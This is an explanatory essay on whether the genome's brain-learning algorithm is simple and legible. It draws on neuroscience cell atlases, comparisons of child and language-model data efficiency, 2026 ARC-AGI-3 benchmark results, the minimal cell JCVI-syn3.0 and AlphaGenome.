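In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone explains why evolution couldn't rely on simple rewards for surviving and reproducing. They would arrive too late, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Evolution therefore added rewards for behaviors that help animals survive and reproduce, such as play and exploration. People are born inclined to attend to faces and voices, and beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another largely because their rewards differ, even though their cortices are built in much the same way.

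Patel thought this might also explain how so small a genome can produce so capable a brain. A reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take little space. This underestimates the space needed, because a line that penalises nearby spiders works only if something else can detect spiders. When Patel pointed out that the Steering Subsystem would need its own visual system, Marblestone agreed that it was still complicated. He therefore expected much of the brain's share of the genome to go into wiring that subsystem.

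### More kinds of cell below the cortex

The physical evidence for this view comes mainly from cell atlases. To make them, researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells from mouse brains, then grouped the cells by similarity. Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who have both worked on such atlases, review the results in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). Researchers found thousands of types of cell across the brain, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied part, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. Researchers also found that different areas of the cortex contained largely the same types in different proportions.

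Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with a power law:

number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)^a

The exponent a is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. For example, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only 10 times as many types if a were 0.5, but about 250 times as many if a were 1.2.

Marblestone explains that instincts might need so many cell types because an inborn reflex requires particular neurons to find one another without learning, whereas neurons in the cortex can start with fairly generic connections and adjust them through learning. The neurons in a reflex most likely find one another by carrying distinctive proteins on their surfaces, which makes them distinct types. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without letting food into the airway. Experiments on rodents have linked specific groups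 of cells to thirst, itching, nausea and the experience of being alone.

The atlases fit the theory well, but they count types of cell rather than algorithms. A computer chip can run any program with only a few kinds of component, so a short list of cell types doesn't prove that the cortex runs only one algorithm. The atlases are independent support for the theory, but the two researchers' interpretation of them isn't, because they credit Byrnes with inspiring their division of the brain and helping with the writing, and thank Marblestone for his advice.

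### How inborn rewards could reach new ideas

During the interview, Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening and objecting that Marblestone had described his theory badly. The thought was embarrassing, but the genome contains nothing about LeCun, podcasts or theories of AI. An inborn capacity for shame must somehow become attached to ideas that didn't exist when it evolved.

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome can almost never specify a circuit that detects a particular idea and triggers a feeling in response. The genome can connect a circuit to the cells that carry signals out of the eye because those cells are always in the same place, but each person learns the idea of death separately, and nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent it. One objection is that important ideas might reliably end up in similar places.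 The essay's answer is that people born blind care about others too, even though their brains develop very differently.

Byrnes's solution is a kind of circuit he calls a Thought Assessor, which learns to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Suppose a baby flinches whenever something small and dark moves quickly towards its body. An inborn visual circuit in the brainstem can trigger this without any concept of a spider. Meanwhile, the cortex is learning to recognise objects and words. The Thought Assessor for flinching receives signals from many cortical neurons. It learns by strengthening its connections to the neurons that tend to be active just before a flinch and weakening the rest. If the neurons that represent spiders predict flinches well, then years later hearing "There's a spider on your back" can set off much the same reaction, even if no spider is visible.

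With this arrangement, the genome has to supply the flinch, a crude trigger for it and a general-purpose predictor. The predictor then finds the neurons that represent spiders, so the genome doesn't have to specify where they will be. Byrnes proposes that the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which could all work in the same way. That would make the algorithm easier to work out, because a researcher who understood one predictor would have the general method for connecting any inborn reward to any learned idea.

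Some animals have brain machinery that looks suitable. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song. These corrective signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. The songbird evidence shows that the brain can generate rewards from something it has learned, but not that it uses Thought Assessors to do so. Marblestone acknowledges that the details are far from validated, and that testing them properly would probably take several years and some very large brain-mapping projects.

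### Bigger brains and distant relatives

Salamon and colleagues took the link between brain size and intelligence as a sign that evolution could produce a cleverer animal by adding more of the same material. Chen and Macosko similarly say that the human cortex grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex in only 6 million years because the cells that produce its neurons divided more, without any need for new cell types. Marblestone also leans towards thinking that other mammals already had much of the algorithm. Patel suggested that social learning made a large cortex more worthwhile, because people who could learn from their elders had more to learn, and Marblestone agreed.

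Brain size is only a rough guide, however. An elephant's brain is roughly three times as heavy as a person's, but its cortex has only about a third as many neurons. Patel pointed out that primate brains gain neurons more efficiently than rodent brains as they grow, which suggests that something about the primate cortex made it easier to enlarge.

*Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) proposes that rodents, primates, humans and whales have four distinct levels of intelligence, each with a different architecture for sending feedback signals through the brain. Wack points to the density of ion channels, the pores neurons use to produce electrical signals. In the cortex, this density follows the same rule in nine of the ten mammal species measured, and humans are the exception. Wack thinks human neurons have fewer channels to save energy for long-distance connections. But the brain could change how it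 uses energy without changing its learning rule. The paper is a perspective article, and the channel measurements don't establish its four levels.

*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main parts of the brain vary together in size across mammals, except that groups with a relatively large neocortex (the six-layered kind) tend to have a smaller limbic system, which includes areas involved in smell and memory. The paper attributes this pattern to two computational systems. If these systems learn in different ways, researchers would have to understand at least two algorithms, though not a large collection of them.

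Complex learning has also evolved in several distant groups of animals. Salamon and colleagues list octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, and conclude that complex learning evolved relatively easily from something like a flatworm. These lineages are not all independent, which weakens the evidence. According to Chen and Macosko, the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a learning system and a steering system, so crows and primates may have built on the same inherited systems. Octopuses, which are not vertebrates, are a much better example of separate evolution.

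If evolution found several good learning algorithms, there may be many that do the same job as the human one, which would improve the odds that people could find one of them. But octopuses and crows have not learned algebra, so their brains may lack whatever made human intelligence general. Salamon and colleagues also suggest, in line with Tooby's view, that animals with quite different collections of specific abilities could each approximate general intelligence, as people do when they use mental pictures to reason about abstract ideas.

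### What researchers would have to work out

A single cortical algorithm would make the research much easier to organise. Neuroscientists could study whichever patch of cortex was most convenient, even in a mouse, and expect most of what they learned to apply elsewhere. They could copy the layout of the 180 areas from existing maps without understanding why the areas are arranged that way. They might even ignore the cerebellum, since, as Byrnes notes, people have lived independently and held jobs without one.

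The learning rule would still be hard to identify. Neural networks usually calculate their slopes by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error, layer by layer. Neuroscientists widely agree that real neurons can't do exactly this, and they have proposed many substitutes without settling on one. Byrnes expects the answer to be simple, because a general learner has to rely on patterns found almost everywhere, such as that things are often made of other things. He can't see how a hopelessly convoluted algorithm could have enabled people to invent quantum mechanics, which is so unlike anything our ancestors dealt with. Even so, he won't say whether working out the learning parts of the brain will take 5 years, 20 or 100.

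If Tooby is right, the individual programs might be easier to understand than a general learning rule, because each has a definite purpose. A team studying face recognition knows what the program has to do and can tell when its own version works. The difficulty would be that there are many programs, and that no team could discover how they combine by studying only one. Gottfried would not get his conceptual breakthrough, but the legibility hypothesis could still be true if enough specialists had enough time.

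Marblestone's account separates a part of the problem that may be simple from the Steering Subsystem, which probably isn't. Chen and Macosko warn that neuroscientists can't count on finding shared principles there and will have to study thousands of cell types in detail. Engineers could skip most of these, such as the ones that control swallowing, because an AGI wouldn't need them. But researchers can't switch on particular cells in a child who is learning to talk, as they can in a mouse, to see how behavior changes. The inborn rewards that matter most for human intelligence may therefore be among the hardest to study.

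This matters for Gottfried's giraffe. If children learn so much from so little mainly because the cortex has a better learning rule than neural networks do, discovering that rule would give him what he wants. But if they do it mainly because of hundreds of well-chosen rewards, a machine using that rule could still need far more examples than a child. Its designers would then also have to decipher the rewards or invent others that work equally well.

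## What human skill at new tasks says about the algorithm

In *A Dialogue on AGI*, Gottfried sees a child's ability to learn the word "giraffe" from one photograph as evidence of a better learning algorithm, while Edmund attributes it to evolution's long head start.

A three-year-old who sees the photograph has already spent thousands of hours looking at dogs, horses and picture books, which neither of them mentions. Machines can also learn from one example after enough preparation. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a program trained on 30 other alphabets. The program's designers had also built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes, much as Edmund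 thinks evolution builds useful assumptions into a child.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The giraffe example is weak evidence about it because the amount of data depends on whether we start counting at the photograph, at birth or with the first animals.

The start that Edmund thinks evolution gave children also has to fit into the 100 megabytes or less of human DNA that seems to be under natural selection. The weights of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, take up about 800 gigabytes. Evolution drew on far more experience than Meta did, but very little of the result could be passed on. Shuvaev and colleagues' artificial genomes show that a small genome can supply a lot of inborn skill, so Edmund could still be right that the start was valuable, but it can't have been as large as the contents of a trained network.

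### A child's words and a model's

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded American families at home and reported in 2017 that young children heard about 12,000 words a day from adults. At that rate, a child hears about 57 million words by age 13, and researchers often use 100 million as a generous upper limit.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is over 11 trillion words, more than 110,000 times the child's 100 million. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. A child who heard 12,000 words a day would need about 6 million years to hear that much.

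Children also learn from what they see. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun estimated that this was about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had trained on. But most of those bytes add nothing new, because what a person sees barely changes from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, which suggests that vision does not explain most of the gap in words.

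### Giving machines a child's data

Some researchers have trained machines on roughly as much data as a child or a young animal gets. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. That year's winner, from the University of Oslo, scored higher overall than a model trained on trillions of words. But the tests covered grammar and simple language understanding, and the winning program could not hold a conversation, which a five-year-old can do. It also trained on the same text many times.

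Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words people spoke in the video. The 61 hours they used covered about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and had it choose the matching picture from four. It was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. Vong's network came close to CLIP's score with far less data, although recognising a few dozen common objects is a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

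The closest comparison is with newborn chicks, because experimenters can control everything a chick sees. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was shown on a screen, and found that they could recognise it from new angles. The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick moving around it would see. A transformer trained on these images could also recognise the object from new angles. They concluded in 2023 that the transformer needed no more data than the chicks. But the researchers had to train a small extra program on labelled examples to read the network's answer, whereas the chicks showed what they recognised by walking towards it.

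These experiments make Gottfried's complaint look overstated for vision and grammar, but they don't test whether a machine could learn algebra from only as much data as a child gets.

### The argument from new skills

Vision and movement are poor tests of the learning algorithm anyway, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for them. A more promising approach is to look at skills that are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for:

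1. People learn mathematics, programming and rocket engineering well, from fairly little experience.
2. Natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at these subjects.
3. The ability must therefore come from a general learning rule rather than an evolved prior, meaning knowledge or bias that evolution built in.
4. A rule that works for so many unrelated subjects is probably simple.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a version of this argument in November 2025. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution has probably given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. A five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, so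 Sutskever accepts that evolution may have helped with this ability. He doesn't think the same explanation works for mathematics and programming. If people learn quickly and reliably in a field that barely existed until recently, he said, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

Patel noted that models already outperform the average person at mathematics and coding, but Sutskever's claim is about how people learn these subjects. Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, because that student has something that will carry over to other work. Sutskever added that by the age of 15, people know much less than a model but understand what they know more deeply.

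Byrnes argues that rocket engineering, like quantum mechanics, has only very broad similarities with anything our ancestors did, such as toolmaking, botany or tracking animals. An algorithm that can learn all of these can make only very general assumptions, such as that related events tend to be close together in space and time, so he thinks it can't be very intricate.

Sutskever's version depends on people learning better than machines do, so it will weaken if machines catch up. Byrnes relies only on the fact that people can learn rocket engineering at all, which will remain true however good AI becomes. They also disagree about vision, since Byrnes thinks even the visual cortex learns from scratch.

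Sutskever and Byrnes also draw different conclusions. Sutskever infers that current AI lacks some principle of machine learning. He has opinions about what it is but wouldn't discuss them in public, so others can't judge whether it is simple. Byrnes concludes that people could work out the algorithm, which is the conclusion Gottfried needs.

### How well people learn new subjects

It is much safer to claim that people learn from little data than that they learn with little effort. People don't learn mathematics easily. An hour a day for 180 days a year over 12 years of school comes to 2,160 hours, and many adults still can't do much algebra. Few people try rocket engineering, and universities select those who do partly for their ability in mathematics. But even if a teacher talked without pause for all 2,160 hours, a student would hear only about 20 million words, far less than language models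 are typically trained on.

How well people reason also depends on the subject matter more than it would if they applied a general rule. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox showed students four cards and asked which they needed to turn over to check a rule. None chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when it was a logically identical rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Cosmides later argued that people have an inborn program for detecting cheats, while other psychologists think familiarity explains the difference. On either account, people did well because they already had something, inborn or learned, that helped with that kind of problem.

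### Old abilities in new subjects

Natural selection can give people abilities that are useful for mathematics without selecting for mathematical skill itself. For example, if an ability to judge distances helped our ancestors throw stones, it might also help their descendants with geometry.

Reading, which is only about 5,000 years old, shows how this could work. Experienced readers of quite different scripts recognise written words with a patch of cortex in nearly the same place. In people who never learned to read, this patch responds to faces and objects. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling, because a new skill takes over machinery that already did something similar. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians as they judged advanced statements in algebra, geometry and other fields. The active areas overlapped with those people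 use for simple numbers and were largely separate from those used for language.

Programming fits the general-rule view better. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that reading code relies mainly on a network of brain areas that is active during many kinds of difficult task, from arithmetic to spatial puzzles. These areas could be running a general learning algorithm, or a general problem-solving method that an adult has spent decades acquiring.

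In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge when they learn something new. They wrote a simple video game, which people finished in about two minutes. They then kept the underlying game the same but changed the pictures so that familiar clues no longer helped, for example by disguising ladders and enemies and making objects hard to tell from the background. People now took more than 20 minutes. Most of the changes made little difference to a standard learning program, which had no such earlier knowledge. Much of people's speed at a new game therefore comes from what they already know. The experiment doesn't show how much of this knowledge is inborn, because all the participants had years of experience with objects.

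Human learning may also not be fully general. A list of school subjects makes it look more general than it is, because schools teach subjects that people have managed to learn. Nobody learns to read a QR code by eye or to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, though computers can do both. An evolved prior that suited only some kinds of pattern would produce a similar mixture of successes and failures.

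The evolved prior need not be large for any of this to hold. But the argument from new skills depends on an evolved prior and a general rule being alternatives, and the evidence is compatible with people using both a good rule and some quite specific assumptions about objects and space.

### What culture supplies

A child who learns long division in a few weeks is learning a method that took many people centuries to develop. Notation helps too, since 47 times 36 is much easier to work out in ordinary digits than in Roman numerals. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects exactly when they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember the number. So even exact counting beyond a few objects seems to be partly an invention that children learn from the people around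 them.

If culture contributes so much to learning, a person's quick progress is weaker evidence about their own learning algorithm. Teachers choose the examples, put them in a sensible order and correct mistakes. The hours a student spends learning also don't include the thousands of hours of trial and error that produced the textbook.

However, culture doesn't explain the gap between people and language models, because the models train on the textbooks too, along with much other text. It also doesn't refute Byrnes's version of the argument. People invented mathematics and rocketry without help from any other species, so human brains must be able to discover such things as well as learn them, even if discovery takes many brains and several centuries.

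### Computation per example

Brains might also learn more from each example by doing more computation on it. Sutskever said that matching human learning could be harder if neurons do more computation than people think and if that computation plays an important role.

There is some evidence that a biological neuron does more computation than a single unit in an artificial network, although machine-learning researchers usually treat the two as roughly equivalent. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and they needed five to eight layers to do it.

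Even ordinary estimates of the brain's computing power suggest that a child does far more with each word than a language model does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain. A 13-year-old has been awake for about 2.4 × 10^8 seconds, so with 100 million words the calculation is

10^15 × 2.4 × 10^8 ÷ 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 operations per word

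Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 on about 11.7 trillion words, or roughly 3.2 × 10^12 operations per word. The child's figure is about 700 times as high. The comparison is very rough, because Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and children use most of their computing power for things other than words.

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that larger language models need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach the same performance. If the human advantage comes mostly from the size of the brain, Gottfried's missing piece may not exist. That would support Edmund's case for scaled learning, but it would not make the genome's algorithm any harder to understand. The algorithm could still be a simple rule running on a very large brain, as believers in the legibility hypothesis hope.

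### A general rule need not be simple

The last step of the argument depends on an intuition that an intricate algorithm works only in the situations that shaped it. Sutskever made a similar point when he explained why simple emotions still serve people well in the modern world. He said that complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a very broad range of situations.

This is plausible for something that someone has to specify in advance, because each detailed assumption about the world could be wrong in a new field. But an algorithm can be complicated without containing detailed assumptions about any subject. It might have many parts for deciding what to remember, how fast to change, when to stop exploring and which earlier skill to try. These parts would all be useful in almost any field, and evolution had time to add them one by one.

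Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an engineered system of this kind, which used an openly available language model to learn unfamiliar games. It tried short batches of moves, then kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and the scripts it could reuse. None of these methods is specific to a particular game. Frieder nevertheless attributes the system's high ranking to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component. The example shows that a broadly useful learner can have many parts, though the brain may be organized more simply.

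Language models are a more direct counterexample, because they can learn from a few examples with fixed weights, and nobody can write down the procedure they use. Byrnes could answer that a short training program produced the weights, just as a simple cortical rule might produce an adult who is good at learning engineering. On that view, the genome's part could still be simple, but an adult's skill at new tasks may be mostly learned and so reveal little about the rule that built it.

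### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of how well AI learns things it has not seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest test, describes small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to press keys or click on squares, see what happens and work out how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

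The designers kept out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, simple physics like bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act on purpose. A person who does well is therefore using prior knowledge, but that knowledge can be written as a short list.

The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the median for first-time human players who completed that level. Those players came from a group of about 500 members of the public. Thinking and running a program on the side don't count as actions.

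In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By July the best verified score had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the test setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports Astra's scores in two setups. In the Standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score there was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives Standard scores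 for three other models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for the same models.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup with preserved reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after each move. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts it in principle. He told The Decoder that he allows general-purpose settings open to all of a company's customers, but not software custom-made for the benchmark.

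Software of the second kind can make a large difference. Zeng and colleagues had older models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. So some of what looked like poor learning in early 2026 came from failing to use abilities the models already had.

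With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models began to solve the games, but once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact algebra of objects, positions and rules, using a shorthand it made up as it went along, which may help explain its efficiency.

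### Learning or only performance

Astra learned the rules by playing, since it could not have looked them up, and it worked them out in fewer moves than most people needed. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people on this set of skills, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, and the real world is much messier.

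We can infer much less from the result about how efficiently Astra learned before it played the games. The comparison starts from the first move, after Astra's training and the human player's childhood. Sutskever thinks pre-training is meant to serve as both childhood and evolution, which would make this a reasonable starting point. But starting there doesn't reduce the gap between how many words Astra and a person learn from.

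Practice on similar tasks could also explain some of the improvement. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark, solve them and train on the solutions, until little in the test is new. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours in the puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. The new games are harder to mass-produce, and the designers rejected ones that were too similar to the others. But we can't tell from the scores how much relevant practice a model has had.

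Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't always carry over to another. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the previous benchmark, whose puzzles also require working out new rules from a few examples. But the model scored 2.55% on the games. One would expect the same gap in Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice, though the best models now do well on both.

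A better test of the learning rule is to start a network from random weights and give it very little data. Vakde did this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, using a small transformer and only about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the original version of the benchmark and 7% in the harder second version. Faisal reports that by December, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. The methods are improving quickly, but these networks learned only to solve coloured-grid puzzles.

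The 2026 results count against Gottfried's claim that learning a new task from little experience requires a breakthrough beyond deep learning. They also weaken Sutskever's version of the argument from new skills, at least for tasks that take minutes. But Astra's weights did not change as it played, so it would have to learn the same game again if someone deleted its notes and history. A person who takes up rocket engineering keeps adding to what they know for years. Sutskever regards that kind of continual learning as central to human intelligence, and a benchmark of short games doesn't measure it.

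## Attempts to reverse-engineer genomes and brains

Human skill is indirect evidence about the genome's algorithm. Biologists also try to reverse-engineer genomes and nervous systems, usually starting with the smallest they can find. Their results bear on two of the projects the legibility hypothesis could refer to: working out the design from DNA and recovering it from brains.

### Why the sequence doesn't show the design

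The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger of the Free University of Berlin argues that the only way to get from a genome to a brain is to grow one. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, in which he describes growth as a loop. Cells use some of their genes to make proteins and other products, and these products change which genes the cells use next. A particular step may be possible only once in an animal's life. A gene's contribution therefore depends on the embryo's state when a cell uses the gene, and nobody can work out that contribution from the gene's sequence alone.

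One of Hiesinger's comparisons is with Rule 110, a program that runs on a row of 0s and 1s. At each step, a cell becomes 1 unless the old values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour were 111, 100 or 000. Eight bits are enough to specify this rule, yet with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. As far as anyone knows, there is no general shortcut for finding out what the row will look like after a million steps, so one has to run them. Hiesinger thinks the same is true of brains. "The self-assembling brain knows no shortcuts," according to Princeton University Press's summary of his book, *The Self-Assembling Brain*.

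Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that, apart from the make-up of proteins, DNA mainly encodes how strongly various molecules stick to one another. These attractions influence which genes each cell uses, and the rest follows from chemistry, physics and the signals that cells exchange. More familiar comparisons fail because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a finger or a brain area, as part of a blueprint corresponds to part of a building, and because the genome isn't a list of explicit instructions like a computer program.

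They prefer to compare the genome with part of an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. If the network is trained on pictures of horses, the middle layer has too few numbers to store them all, so it ends up with a compressed description of what horses have in common. The second half of the network can turn this description into pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the middle layer and the growing embryo does the rebuilding. The numbers in the middle layer rarely stand for single features such as ears. Similarly, most traits depend on many genetic differences with tiny effects, and most of these differences affect several traits.

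If they are right, the genome is more like a network's trained weights than like the one-line rule that adjusts them, which favours Edmund. But tangled instructions can still build something that people understand. Many genes help to build the heart, but people knew it was a pump long before they knew about genes. Mitchell and Cheney also point out that researchers can often adjust one feature of a generated face, such as its apparent age, by changing a combination of numbers in the middle layer. So even a code that spreads each feature over many numbers can be partly readable.

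Mitchell and Cheney's account also suggests that growth is more predictable than Rule 110. Changing one cell in Rule 110's row can alter everything that follows, whereas embryos nearly always produce a working brain despite random chemical fluctuations and dozens of new mutations. Mitchell and Cheney borrow the biologist Conrad Waddington's 1957 comparison of a developing cell to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Small knocks seldom move the ball out of its valley, so somebody who knew where the valleys were could predict roughly where it would end up without following every bounce.

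Researchers have had some success with shortcuts of this kind. *Constructive connectomics* describes a simulation in which growing nerve fibres find their way across a mouse brain by following patterns of gene activity. These fibres reached more distant and more specific targets than randomly wandering fibres did, and their connections formed blocks like those in real brains. The team assessed this resemblance only qualitatively and did not compare the result with a measured wiring map.

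Hiesinger's claim is also specific to human brains. He told TechTalks that growth is the only known way to get the information that makes human brains human into a network. He conceded that nobody had yet shown that growing an artificial network achieves anything ordinary deep learning can't. Since 2021, AI systems have become far more general without being grown. His argument counts strongly against reading the brain's design from DNA, but almost nobody proposes that, and a functional equivalent doesn't need to contain whatever makes human brains human.

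### A cell with 473 genes

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0 by removing genes from a larger bacterium until nearly everything left was necessary for growth. They had first tried to design a minimal genome from what biologists already knew about genes, but according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, that design didn't produce a living cell. They then inserted pieces of DNA throughout the larger bacterium's genome, disrupting genes to find out which ones it could do without.

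The finished cell had 473 genes, and *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that the exact functions of 149 were unknown. For 79 of these, researchers couldn't suggest even a broad category. Missing data was not the problem, because they had chosen every letter of the genome and built it from chemicals.

Biologists have since assigned likely functions to several dozen of the mystery genes. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) examined 56 that still had no informative label. They compared the proteins these genes encode with databases of known proteins, using the sequences and the three-dimensional shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. They found informative similarities for 16, mostly to proteins that move substances through the cell's outer membrane or that help other bacteria fight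 viruses and other invaders. The other 40 are still unexplained.

Even among the 16, several are puzzling because they resemble enzymes but lack the parts that would make them work, yet the cell can't grow normally without them. Two of these look like disabled versions of toxins. Deleting the gene for one may do harm only by disturbing neighbouring genes, but Mushegian and colleagues don't think this explains why the cell needs the other, so that protein must have a second function that nobody has identified.

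Most of this progress also depended on earlier experiments with other species. A protein's resemblance to a known sugar transporter is informative only because somebody has already found out what the transporter does. Such comparisons will be less helpful for any aspect of human intelligence that has no well-understood relative.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated a close relative of the cell, with a few more genes, through a whole cycle of growth and division. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* says that simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days of computer time, about 80 times as long as the cell takes. On average, the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The simulation also matched measurements such as the number of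 ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. It did not track individual atoms, and the researchers used data from real cells to guide how the membrane grew.

People can build this cell, keep it alive and simulate it fairly accurately without being able to explain dozens of its parts, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants a working copy of a biological system. The unexplained parts are discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand the human genome by reading it, since it has at least 40 times as many genes and has to build a brain as well as keep cells alive.

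### What AI models of DNA predict

AI systems can now find patterns in DNA that no person could find by eye. One of the best is AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model trained on human and mouse data and described in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). It takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts what laboratory instruments would record there, such as how active each gene is and which parts other molecules can reach. It makes 5,930 such predictions for human DNA, covering many kinds of cell.

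AlphaGenome's main use is to predict what happens when a DNA letter changes. It equalled or beat the best earlier model on 25 of 26 tests of this. One test used genetic differences known to raise or lower a gene's activity. At a confidence threshold where 90% of predictions got the direction right, AlphaGenome made predictions for 41% of the differences, compared with 19% for the earlier model. Researchers can also change the letters one at a time in the model's input to see which ones affect its predictions, and this often picks out short sequences that biologists already know are important.

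Avsec and colleagues say that AlphaGenome still has difficulty capturing how gene activity differs between cell types, and that it underestimates the effects of DNA switches far from the genes they control. Both weaknesses matter a lot for brains. All the cells in a brain have nearly the same genome, so the differences between neurons depend on how their genes are controlled.

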